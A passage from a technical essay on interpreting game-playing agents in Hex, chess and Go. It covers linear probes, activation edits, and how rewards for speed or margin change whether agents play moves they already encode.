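The two ladder patterns had low selectivity for a different reason. The probes detected them easily, but the control probes also scored well. Lovering and colleagues think this is because ladders run along the edges and have fewer possible configurations. Shuffling sends a few fixed cells to a few other fixed cells, so a control probe can learn the new ones. Suppose a probe is right 96 per cent of the time on ladders and its control 90 per cent, while the figures for bridges are 85 and 60. The ladder's selectivity is only 6 points, compared with 25 for the bridge, even though its probe is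 more accurate. A tester should therefore report both accuracies along with the difference.

Dead and captured cells also had lower probe scores, which is some evidence that indifference doesn't fully explain the agent's failures on them. But the templates may have been harder for a linear probe to detect. If several different arrangements counted as "dead", a single set of weights had to cover them all.

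### Playing a pattern before encoding it

For most patterns, the agent's pass rate began to improve before the probe's accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a pattern first, and that the network then comes to encode it by learning to copy the search's move probabilities. The ladders were an exception because the probes detected them easily.

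This order makes sense because the search can find the winning reply on a forced bridge board by trying it, even before the network favours it. An agent can therefore pass the test before its network contains anything for a probe to find. Once the network starts to suggest the right reply, the search can use its 64 nodes on later moves.

The probe and the test of the full agent therefore measure different things. For a fair comparison, a tester should compare the probe's result with the policy's pass rate without search. If the agent passes only with search and the probe detects nothing, the two results are consistent. But the agent might fail with a smaller search budget, or in a position where the benefit appears too late for the search to reach it.

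The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers dated the first improvement by a 5 per cent increase over the starting value. A random player passes a forced test about once in 60 tries, so a few extra passes are enough to reach that threshold. A probe needs to gain more points, because it can score at least 50 per cent by guessing. The pass rate could therefore cross its threshold first even if the agent and its network learned a bridge at the same moment. There were also only about 20 checkpoints, so a gap of one checkpoint covers about a twentieth of the training run. The learned board layout improved at about the same time as the probes, so it doesn't explain the earlier rise in the pass rate either.

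### Four combinations of pass rate and probe result

A tester with both measurements will find one of four combinations.

| Pass rate | Probe | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network encodes the pattern and the agent plays accordingly | The agent chooses its moves by a simpler rule, such as blocking |
| High | Low | The search finds the move without much help from the network | The network encodes the pattern in a form the probe can't read |
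| Low | High | The information is there, but the agent doesn't act on it | The probe reads something that usually accompanies the pattern |
| Low | Low | The agent lacks the concept | The test boards are unfamiliar and spoil both measurements |

The interpretation of the third combination depends on whether the failures came in forced positions. If they didn't, the agent's indifference between winning moves is a natural explanation. If they did, something else must have stopped the information from affecting its choice of move.

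The bridge and the larger connecting patterns were closer to the second row partway through training and fall into the first by the end. Dead and captured cells fit no row neatly, because the agent passed about 75 per cent of those tests and the probe scores were lower but not absent. No particular score marks the point at which a concept is present, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) acknowledge about their own probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. It is sensible to compare a score with the one the same method gives for a pattern that the agent clearly uses.

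Two averages can also agree when the things they measure are unrelated. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplays a pattern on the same boards where the probe misses it, and they ran no causal test. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 100 boards. If the probe misses the pattern on 15 of those 20 and on only 4 of the other 80, recognition and use are probably linked. If it misses the pattern on 4 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, its miss rate is 20% in both groups, and its errors don't help explain why the agent failed. Even a clear link could arise because crowded boards are hard for both the probe and the agent, so the tester would still need to change the network's activations and see whether its play changes.

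### Correct moves that Leela's network discards

The best evidence that a network can encode an answer and still play a different move comes from Leela Chess Zero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) examined the 15 layers of one of its networks without any search. At each layer, they stopped the later layers from contributing and recorded the move the network would choose. In many puzzles with one clearly best move, an inner layer ranked that move first but the full network chose another. They call these forgotten puzzles.

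They collected 8,648 of them from puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They also required the network to give each later move of the solution more than 50 per cent probability once the correct moves before it had been played. So the network could follow the winning line but didn't start it. The correct lines involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of cases, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. The network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move in 97.0 per cent of cases.

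Earlier work had found that this network represents future moves of a winning line. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same mechanism. In one part of the network, a single connection carries information from the square of the player's next move back to the square of the current one. In 61.6 per cent of the puzzles, cutting it affected the correct move more than cutting all 4,095 other connections in that part. A probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles the network solved.

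The indifference we saw in Hex might explain some of these cases, because the other moves in these puzzles are much worse but don't always lose. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training data. The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits, so training on these positions would have pushed the network firmly towards the solution. The researchers think the positions probably never came up in training, and that the last layers apply a preference for safe play that works well in ordinary games.

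They tested this explanation by changing the activations. They used measures of safety from an older version of Stockfish to find a direction that reduces the influence of the opponent's threats on the policy, and added it at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. At the best strength, its solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Adding random directions helped much less.

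This is strong evidence that a preference for safety affects which move the network plays, but weaker evidence that the change uncovers solutions that were already there. On the general set, the changed network solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. Combined with the other figures, this implies about 280 and 240 new solutions respectively. Many puzzles have an aggressive answer, so a push towards aggression would solve some of them even where no layer had already found the answer. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that the inner solution helped, but not that it accounts for every recovery.

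A network can fail in a position with one clearly best move and still contain the relevant information. Lovering and colleagues call a failure on their forced boards good evidence that the network does not represent the concept. Leela's network is a counterexample, at least when it plays without search. With enough search, Leela finds the forgotten moves, even though the final layer favors other moves. Failures that persist as the search grows are therefore better evidence of a missing concept than the policy's failures alone.

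### What a failed probe can miss

A probe can detect only what it is designed to read. The usual example is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that linear probes could recover the board accurately once researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Someone who had tried only black and white labels on the same network might have concluded that it encoded the board in a complicated way, or hardly at all.

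A simple probe's successes are easier to trust, because a powerful probe might learn to compute the concept itself. But a simple probe can also miss information that the network has. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes with a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero, and they describe how this could happen. Suppose one group of units marks the square of any queen that can be captured. A probe with few nonzero weights may cover only the squares where this happens most often.

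One way to estimate what a linear probe missed is to train a more flexible probe on the same activations. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) does this for a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. Probes are scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Linear probes for the strategic situation scored 0.686 before the training and 0.684 after it, while a small neural network used as a probe scored 0.75 and 0.73. The linear probes missed a little, but the more flexible ones didn't show a large gain from training either. A tester should also probe an earlier copy of the network, because without the score from before training, 0.684 might look like something the model had learned from the game.

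The score also depends on which layer the tester probes. In AlphaZero's chess network, McGrath and colleagues found that some information about threats and material was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. They suggest that the network uses the information and then discards it, or converts it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a tester who probes only the last layer could miss a concept that influenced the move.

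Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in the searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. That network learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from the results of its own games. They probed it for six human strategic ideas, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. Accuracy reached about 80 to 85 per cent in the early layers for well-defined ideas, but typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18.

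They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-rank pieces, making memorised openings useless. Strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each idea. Their best method, when trained on standard chess, had these accuracies.

| Idea | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
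| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues see these drops as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the ideas, but the figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The probe was also trained only on standard positions, so some of the drop may come from the probe. With 40 positions that contain an idea and 40 that don't, an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is larger than four of the six drops in the table. Training the probes on Chess960 positions alone didn't restore the accuracy, but 240 positions are very few for a layer with 1,024 numbers per token.

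The decline in the deeper layers may also reflect the limits of the methods. Two of the three used only the activations at the token for the chosen move, so they would miss anything stored at the tokens that describe the board. The third used all 79 tokens, and its scores also fell with depth. But even on standard chess it scored only 57 to 67 per cent, lower than the other two, although it had access to all the information they used. It therefore probably had trouble learning from so few examples. The study gives good reason to look at early layers, but its evidence that the deep layers have lost the concept is weaker.

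### Changing the representation to change the move

To show that an agent uses the information a probe reads, a researcher has to change that information inside the network without changing the actual board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes an early success in Othello. When researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a way to score such a test. The researcher counts every move with a probability above 1 per cent as a prediction, then compares the predictions after the edit with the legal moves on the board the edit was meant to produce.

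An experiment in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, more closely resembles the problem of slow wins. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an agent that normally took the shorter of two paths. The researchers used probes to find the directions in its activations that represented where it would go, then added those directions along the longer path. Editing any of the layers they tried made the agent take the longer path. As a baseline, they made edits of similar size using randomly initialised probes. The trained probes had therefore found information that affects the agent's route, which their accuracy alone could not have shown.

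The Hex study did not include this kind of test, but the same design would suit a bridge. The tester would choose a position where Black wins only because a bridge holds, then shift the activations along the probe's direction until the probe no longer detects a bridge. If the network uses that information, its value estimate should fall well below 1. Random shifts of the same size should have much less effect. The win has to depend on the bridge because, in a position with several separate winning routes, removing one bridge might rightly change nothing. The value estimate is a better measure here than the policy, because an indifferent agent may represent that a bridge secures the win without preferring to fill it.

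A change in the value estimate would still leave some doubt. McGrath and colleagues warn that altering activations can push a network into a state it would never reach in play, so that its later layers produce nonsense. Concepts also overlap, so changing one fact about a position can change others. Their example is a pinned queen, which can't move without exposing its own king to check. In Hex, erasing a bridge might also erase the general signal that Black is winning. The tester could check this by making the same edit on boards where Black wins without a bridge. If the value estimate drops there, the probe's direction isn't specific to bridges.

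### Check on a small chessboard

Training only to win may put little pressure on a network to learn a concept that rarely affects the result. A study of small-board chess seems at first to be an example. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained one agent on a 4×5 board and another on a 6×6 board, both by self-play. They then probed for four concepts, using 250,000 positions with the concept and 250,000 without it for each.

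The 4×5 agent came to encode material advantage, threats to the queen and threats of checkmate. But the probes could barely detect whether its king was in check at any point in training. Yet the agent had learned to draw almost every game, which a full search of the game showed to be the correct result. On the 6×6 board, the probes could detect check, and they kept improving throughout training. McGrath and colleagues could also detect it in AlphaZero's network on the full board.

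Hammersborg and Strümke expected check to be important, because it sharply limits the legal moves and the network has to predict which moves are available. They think the result was weak most likely because legal moves make up a smaller share of all moves on the 4×5 board. Presumably, if most moves are illegal anyway, knowing about check rules out relatively few more.

Check doesn't fit the idea of an unneeded concept very well, though, because ignoring it would lose the game if the rules allowed it. Since they don't, a search that considers only legal moves will always answer a check, whether or not the network detects it. The search similarly supplied the right reply to a bridge early in the Hex agent's training. The restriction to legal moves might help explain how the agent could play so well without encoding check, but it doesn't explain the difference between the boards, since the same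 rules apply on 6×6.

The difference may have come from the agents instead. The 4×5 network had half as many filters in each layer and lacked the skip connections that carry information past a layer unchanged. Probes could read two concepts in the larger network before it had any training, which Hammersborg and Strümke credit to its size and skip connections. The 6×6 agent also trained on 200,000 games, compared with 25,000 for the 4×5 agent. And once nearly every 4×5 game ended in a draw, the value estimate could be right almost every time without using anything about the position. The network would have had decisive games from which to learn the early concepts, but those games might have become too rare before it could learn a concept that took longer. The probes are a less likely cause because the same method worked on the larger board, although a linear probe with few weights could still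 have missed a more scattered encoding in the smaller network.

The draws could be an example of a training signal that doesn't reward further learning, but we can't tell from the study whether they mattered, because the board, the network and the amount of training all changed together. Training the larger network on the 4×5 board for the same number of games would help separate these effects. If check then became readable, the smaller board could not be the whole explanation. If check stayed hard to read, the tester could keep the board and start games from positions where one side can win, which would show whether the constant draws had kept the network from learning the concept.

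## Rewarding speed or margin and testing again

If an agent ignores a bridge in a won position only because it gains nothing by finishing sooner, its pass rate should rise once it has an incentive to finish sooner. Retesting the agent with that incentive tests the indifference explanation more directly than a probe does, because it measures what the agent plays. A tester can add the incentive in three ways, and a higher pass rate means something different in each.

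| What the tester changes | What a higher pass rate shows |
|---|---|
| The rule for choosing moves, with the network fixed | The network and its search already had the information |
| The network, through a little further training | The agent had the concept or learned it quickly |
| The objective, with a new agent trained from scratch | The new objective can produce the behaviour |

Training a new agent from scratch gives the weakest evidence about a failed test, because the agent that failed isn't tested again. The new agent might understand bridges only because its objective gave it more reasons to use them.

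### Leela's slow endgames

Chess players ran into this problem with Leela Chess Zero. In April 2020 a user called 123 asked on the project's forum, "Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?" Dietrich Kappe, who had trained a Leela network just for endgames, replied that the results were good but the games were ugly. Another contributor explained that Leela gives pieces away when losing them doesn't change its predicted result, and that ratings depend on results, not material.

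Some people in the thread thought the problem went beyond style. Jack Lo reported that Leela, with a network more than a year old, had solved 64 of 100 endgame puzzles, while Stockfish had solved 97. Some of Leela's failures were probably real mistakes, at least on puzzles with only one right move, even though it keeps nearly every win in endings with three or four pieces.

Kappe once patched an earlier version to give a small bonus for things like extra material and pawn pushes, and he called the resulting play "semi-pleasing". A tester should avoid this kind of bonus, because if it rewards the concept being tested, a higher pass rate shows only that the bonus works. The reward has to be for speed or margin, so that the agent still has to work out which moves lead to a faster or larger win.

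Leela's developers chose to reward speed. Their May 2020 announcement, *lc0 v0.25 has been released*, introduced the moves-left head, an extra output of the network that Haque and colleagues describe as a prediction of the number of plies (moves by one side) remaining. The developers hoped that the search would use this prediction to take shorter routes to a win, which would change only how Leela chooses its moves once the network has the output. They also hoped to use the prediction while generating training games, so that the network itself would learn not to shuffle its pieces, even when the search ignored the prediction.

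The project's documentation, *Engine parameters*, gives the main settings. The search adds a bonus of at most 0.03 to the value of a move that shortens a win or lengthens a loss, and it does so only if the value is above 0.80 or below −0.80. In simplified form, the bonus for a faster win is

bonus = the smaller of 0.03 and *s* × (plies saved)

Leela Chess Zero used *s* = 0.0027 in season 26 of the Top Chess Engine Championship. With that value, the bonus for saving four plies is about 0.011, and the bonus reaches its limit at about 11 plies.

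The threshold keeps Leela from favoring shorter games before it is clearly winning. In a 2020 forum thread, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, Louis Zulli posted a search of a position that Garry Kasparov had reached against the computer Deep Blue in 1996. Leela's two most-visited moves had values of 0.71 and 0.70 and predicted lengths of 20.8 and 19.5. Both values are below the documented threshold, so the move with the shorter predicted length would earn no bonus.

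Whether a bonus of 0.03 changes the agent's choice depends on its search. In the earlier example, with priors of 0.3 and 0.7 and *c* at 1, the full bonus raises the expected move from 19 to about 23 of the 64 visits, and that move takes the lead only after about 700 visits. Leela searches far more positions than that in a tournament game. But a tester who added the same bonus to an agent with a small search budget might see no change in its pass rate, however well the agent had learned the pattern. With the Hex agent's published setting, where *c* is much lower, the same bonus would raise the expected move's probability from 30 to about 83 per cent.

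Nobody seems to have published how many moves the bonus saves Leela or how it affects Leela's rating. In another forum thread, *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson writes that the moves-left head doesn't appear to add strength but does reduce the "trolling" that Leela's endgames were known for. This is a user's impression, but we would expect it if most of the slow moves had been harmless.

### Points that AlphaGo and SAI gave away

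In Go, a narrow win is the equivalent of a slow win, and a win-only objective rewards it as much as a large one. Players score points for the area they control, and White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second.

In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) write that AlphaGo is known to play suboptimal moves in the endgame, which they attribute to its win-or-lose reward. They cite a published commentary on AlphaGo's games and give two late moves from one game as an example. This shows that AlphaGo sometimes gave points away, but not how often.

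Their own program, SAI, did the same in a match on a 9×9 board against Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength. SAI won the first game by 2.5 points, and its evaluations suggested that it had been playing loosely since move 20. The researchers then handicapped SAI by taking points away. It won with 2 and then 4 points taken away, lost with 6, and won with 6 after the players swapped colours.

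The handicap works like the forced boards in Hex, because it makes the extra points decide the game without changing the network or its objective. SAI scored more points when it needed them to win, so its narrow first win didn't show how well it could play. Five games against one person are too little evidence for a more precise conclusion.

### One network with several incentives

SAI also allows the tester to change the incentive. Its network predicts a whole curve of win probabilities, one for each number of bonus points that the player might receive:

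ρ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*d* + *x*)))

Here *d* is the player's predicted lead, including komi, and *x* is the imagined bonus, which is negative for a penalty. The number β sets how steep the curve is, and it is high when the final score is nearly certain.

An ordinary search uses ρ(0), the chance of winning the actual game. SAI has two settings, λ and μ, that can replace this with a value based on hypothetical penalties. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the search formula.) When both are 0, SAI plays only to win. When λ is 1 and μ is 0, it averages the curve over every penalty from zero up to the one that would make the current position even. When both are 1, it uses only that largest penalty, so it always plays as if the game were even. If SAI is behind, it uses a bonus instead of a penalty.

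Suppose SAI leads by 10 points and β is 1. One move keeps the whole lead and another gives away 2 points.

| Setting | Value of keeping 10 points | Value of keeping 8 points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The network's predictions are the same in all three rows. A search that rewards only winning barely distinguishes the two moves, but a search with either of the other settings clearly favors the better one.

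Morandin and colleagues tried these settings with three strong SAI networks at 1,000 visits per move. The table gives averages over the three. The weak opponent is an early SAI network that the team judged stronger than a strong amateur.

| Setting | Wins as White against the weak network | Average margin of those wins | Wins as Black against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 97.2% | 7.5 points | 30.0% |
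| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 points | 11.5% |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 points | 0.5% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0, only when the win probability is above 50% | 95.5% | 23.5 points | 29.3% |

Against the weak network, the second setting more than doubled the margin and barely changed the win rate. The strong networks therefore already had information about points that the ordinary search wasn't using. The margins cover only the games that SAI won, so a setting that turned narrow wins into losses would raise the average margin without SAI scoring any more points. But even in the third row, this effect would have raised the average only from 7.5 to 8.9 if every additional loss had replaced a half-point win.

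Against an equal opponent, the same settings lowered SAI's win rate. With Black, it won 30 per cent of its games when playing only to win and 11.5 per cent with λ at 1. Morandin and colleagues had expected some loss of strength, because SAI would pass up solid moves for riskier ones when ahead and overestimate its chances when behind. Turning the setting on only when SAI was the favourite almost eliminated the drop in win rate.

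Two strong amateurs also noticed a difference when they examined 40 games won against the weak network, without knowing whether the winner was SAI, with λ at 1, or Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. They put the average margin at 16.0 points for SAI and 6.3 for Leela Zero, and found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's 20 games and 11 of Leela Zero's 20. These are different networks, so the comparison alone can't show that the λ setting was responsible. But when SAI's networks played only to win, they beat the same opponent by an average of 7.5 points, which suggests that the setting explains most of the gap.

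Earlier work on a 7×7 board came closer to rerunning a behavioural test. Morandin and colleagues report that raising λ made SAI more likely to choose the best move in won positions where the score was still open. The best move isn't a named concept like a bridge, but the result is otherwise what indifference predicts.

It may not carry over to the Hex agent, though. SAI's loss depended only on who won, but its training games used many different values of komi. A 5-point lead could win at one value and lose at another, so the network had to learn how large a lead was. Nothing comparable in the Hex agent's training required it to learn how long a win would take. If its network doesn't have that information, a new rule for choosing moves can't bring it out.

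### Trading safe wins for large ones

A simpler method would be to reward the margin of victory directly. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) explains that this can weaken a program because the search averages the values of many possible continuations, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain half-point win.

For example, suppose a safe move always wins by 0.5 points. A gamble wins by 40.5 points one time in five and otherwise loses by 5.5. The gamble averages 3.7 points, so an agent that maximises its average score would choose it and lose four games out of five.

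KataGo avoids this by making points count for less than winning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the value of a final score difference *x* as

*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *w* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*)

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, *b* is the width of the board, and *x*₀ is the score the network predicts at the start of the search. The arctangent flattens out far from *x*₀, so huge wins get little more reward than large ones. Wu set the weight *w* to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

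With *w* at 0.5, *x*₀ at 0 and a 19×19 board, the safe move in the example is worth 1.01 and the gamble is worth −0.60, so KataGo would choose the safe move. With *w* at 0.4, even one extra point near the predicted score is worth about 0.013, the same as raising the chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap, but the paper doesn't measure its effect on margin or strength. In one experiment, Wu removed KataGo's predictions of the final score and of who would own each point on the board, and this version was 190 rating points weaker with the same training compute. But those predictions help the network learn by giving it more detailed feedback on each game, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the preference for a higher score contributes.

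KataGo also shows why training from scratch is hard to interpret. Wu notes that rewarding points can give a useful learning signal even in positions already won or lost. A win-only agent learns little from those positions, so KataGo may acquire endgame concepts that a win-only agent never would. If KataGo passed a test that AlphaGo failed, we couldn't tell whether AlphaGo lacked the concept or had it and didn't use it. Even with the reward for points, KataGo often didn't choose the move with the best incentive in Husna and Müller's endgames.

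### Does a new objective make a different agent?

One objection to all these tests is that an agent with a new objective is a different agent, so its passes are not evidence about the old agent's failures. This is correct when the new agent is trained from scratch. It is also a serious problem when the old agent is briefly trained further, because the extra games might teach it the concept.

A tester could reduce the problem by keeping the tested pattern out of the extra training. Suppose the agent is rewarded for speed on boards without a crescent, one of the larger connecting patterns in Hex, and its pass rate on crescent boards then rises. The agent can't have learned the crescent from the training boards, although it may have learned something about connections that also applies to crescents. The tester could also give an early checkpoint the same training. If the final agent's pass rate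 jumps after 100 updates and the checkpoint needs 10,000, the final agent probably had most of what it needed before the extra training.

The objection is weaker if only the rule for choosing moves has changed. The network is the same, so a higher pass rate shows that it already contained information the original agent could have used, though not that the agent did use it. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the new rule removes an auxiliary factor and leaves the competence unchanged.

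But a rule can also supply the answer, as it did when Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among their network's winning moves. The same could happen in Hex if the tester measured speed by counting the stones needed for the shortest connection. In the three-bridge position, that count is enough to identify the six useful moves, so an agent that had never noticed a bridge would pass.

### A proposed test with a speed tie-break

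Lovering and colleagues tested agents that Jones had already trained to win, and they did not repeat the tests on agents rewarded for speed. The design below is a proposal for doing so.

The tester freezes the Hex network, adds a small output that predicts the number of moves left, and trains only that output on finished games. The agent then searches as usual. Among moves valued within 0.01 of the best, it plays the one with the fewest predicted moves left. KataGo already has a simple rule of this kind. It slightly favours passing when passing and playing on would give the same score.

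A value difference of 0.01 is half a percentage point of win probability. By the agent's estimates, the tie-break could lower the win probability by up to about 5 percentage points over ten moves, so the tester should check that the win rate has not fallen. A wider margin would include more slow moves but also more risky ones.

The tester repeats the procedure with an early checkpoint that fails the forced tests for the same pattern even with a larger search. This comparison agent gets its own moves-left output, trained on the same games. If the improvement comes entirely from the tie-break, both agents should improve by about the same amount.

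The test positions have to be unforced, so that the agent can win without the expected move. The expected move also shouldn't end the game at once, as it does on the bridge boards. Any agent would pass the test on those boards as soon as its search tried the winning move, because no other move could win faster. The larger patterns are more suitable.

Here are invented estimates from the two agents for one position.

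| Move | Trained agent: value | Trained agent: moves left | Early checkpoint: value | Early checkpoint: moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected move | 0.995 | 5 | 0.410 | 14 |
| Slower winning move | 0.990 | 9 | 0.412 | 13 |
| Wasted move | 0.991 | 11 | 0.415 | 14 |
| Losing move | −0.300 | 8 | 0.418 | 12 |

The trained agent gives the first three moves values within 0.01 of each other, so the tie-break applies and selects the expected move. Under the ordinary rule, the agent might have played any of the three, depending on its priors. The early checkpoint gives all four moves similar values, including the one that loses. Its predictions of game length are no better, so the tie-break selects the losing move.

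Over 100 such boards, the pass rates might look like this:

| Invented results | Ordinary rule | Random tie-break | Speed tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Early checkpoint | 25% | 22% | 35% |

The random tie-break is a control. It picks among the near-equal moves with equal probability, which a user called corres suggested in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* as a way to fix Leela's endgames. It wouldn't make Leela win faster, since it ignores game length, but it shows how often the agent would play the expected move by luck if its priors no longer decided between those moves. In this example, the trained agent does much better with the speed tie-break than with the random one, so its predictions of game length must be useful.

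The trained agent gains 45 percentage points from the speed tie-break, and the early checkpoint gains 10. How far chance could explain the difference depends on how many boards changed in each direction. Suppose the trained agent passes 48 boards that it had failed and fails 3 that it had passed, and the checkpoint's figures are 18 and 8. The approximate 95 per cent intervals for the gains are then 34 to 56 points and 0 to 20 points. The 35-point difference between the gains has an interval of about 20 to 50, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

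These results would be good evidence that the trained agent already had information about which moves finish the game quickly and had not been using it. They wouldn't prove that this information concerned the tested pattern, because the trained agent is better at Hex in every way. A stricter test would use a checkpoint that passes the forced tests for some patterns and fails them for others. If the tie-break raised that agent's pass rate mainly for the patterns it could already use in forced positions, general strength would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

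The trained agent might also fail to improve. Before concluding that it lacks the concept, the tester should check whether the moves-left output predicts a shorter game after a useful move than after a wasted one. If the output was trained on the agent's own games, it learned how long a player who wastes moves takes to win. It might then predict about the same length after either move, and the tie-break couldn't separate them. One remedy is to have MoHex, which completes the shortest connection, finish the training games for the winning side. The output would then learn how quickly the agent could win, and both agents would have the same help.
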